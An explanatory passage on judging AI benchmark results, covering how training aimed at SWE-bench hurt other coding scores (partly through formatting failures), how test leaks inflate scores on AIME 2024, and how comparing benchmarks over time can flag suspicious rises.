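Skill at verbal analogies, like skill at chess, is better evidence of other abilities in a person than in a machine. In the comments on his post, Goertzel pointed out that the narrow programs that solved analogies reasonably well had no other useful abilities.

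A system's scores on two tests may differ because the tests measure different abilities, or because somebody has optimised the system for one of them. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) compared seven language models with versions that had received extra training for SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. On three other coding benchmarks, the original models got 52.4% of tasks right and the versions with extra training got 43.1%. One small model improved by more than 13% on SWE-bench but fell from 52.9% to 5.8% on another test.

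However, about 47% of the newly failed tasks failed because of formatting. The retrained models often surrounded their code with extra text that the scoring software couldn't read, and the code might have worked with that text deleted. The other failures were real mistakes in the code, so the extra training did some damage, but less than you would conclude from the scores.

Leaks or special training can raise scores on several tests together, so agreement between tests need not reflect a single underlying property of each system. Dhar and colleagues say people often assume it does. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the old and fresh versions of AIME 2024 ranked the 16 models in a broadly similar order, with a correlation of 0.81. The ranking alone would not have shown that every model did worse on the fresh version, by an average of 14 points.

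Agreement between tests is stronger evidence when the tests have different weaknesses. A single leak could easily affect three written exams that draw on the same websites, but it would be much less likely to affect hidden puzzles, work that people judge, and a chore in an unfamiliar home all at once.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares benchmarks with one another to detect scores that have risen suspiciously since a benchmark's release. If scores on two tests have moved together for years and one set suddenly rises faster, examiners should give the leading models fresh questions before concluding that the ability has improved. This warning sign won't appear if developers have trained equally hard for both tests.
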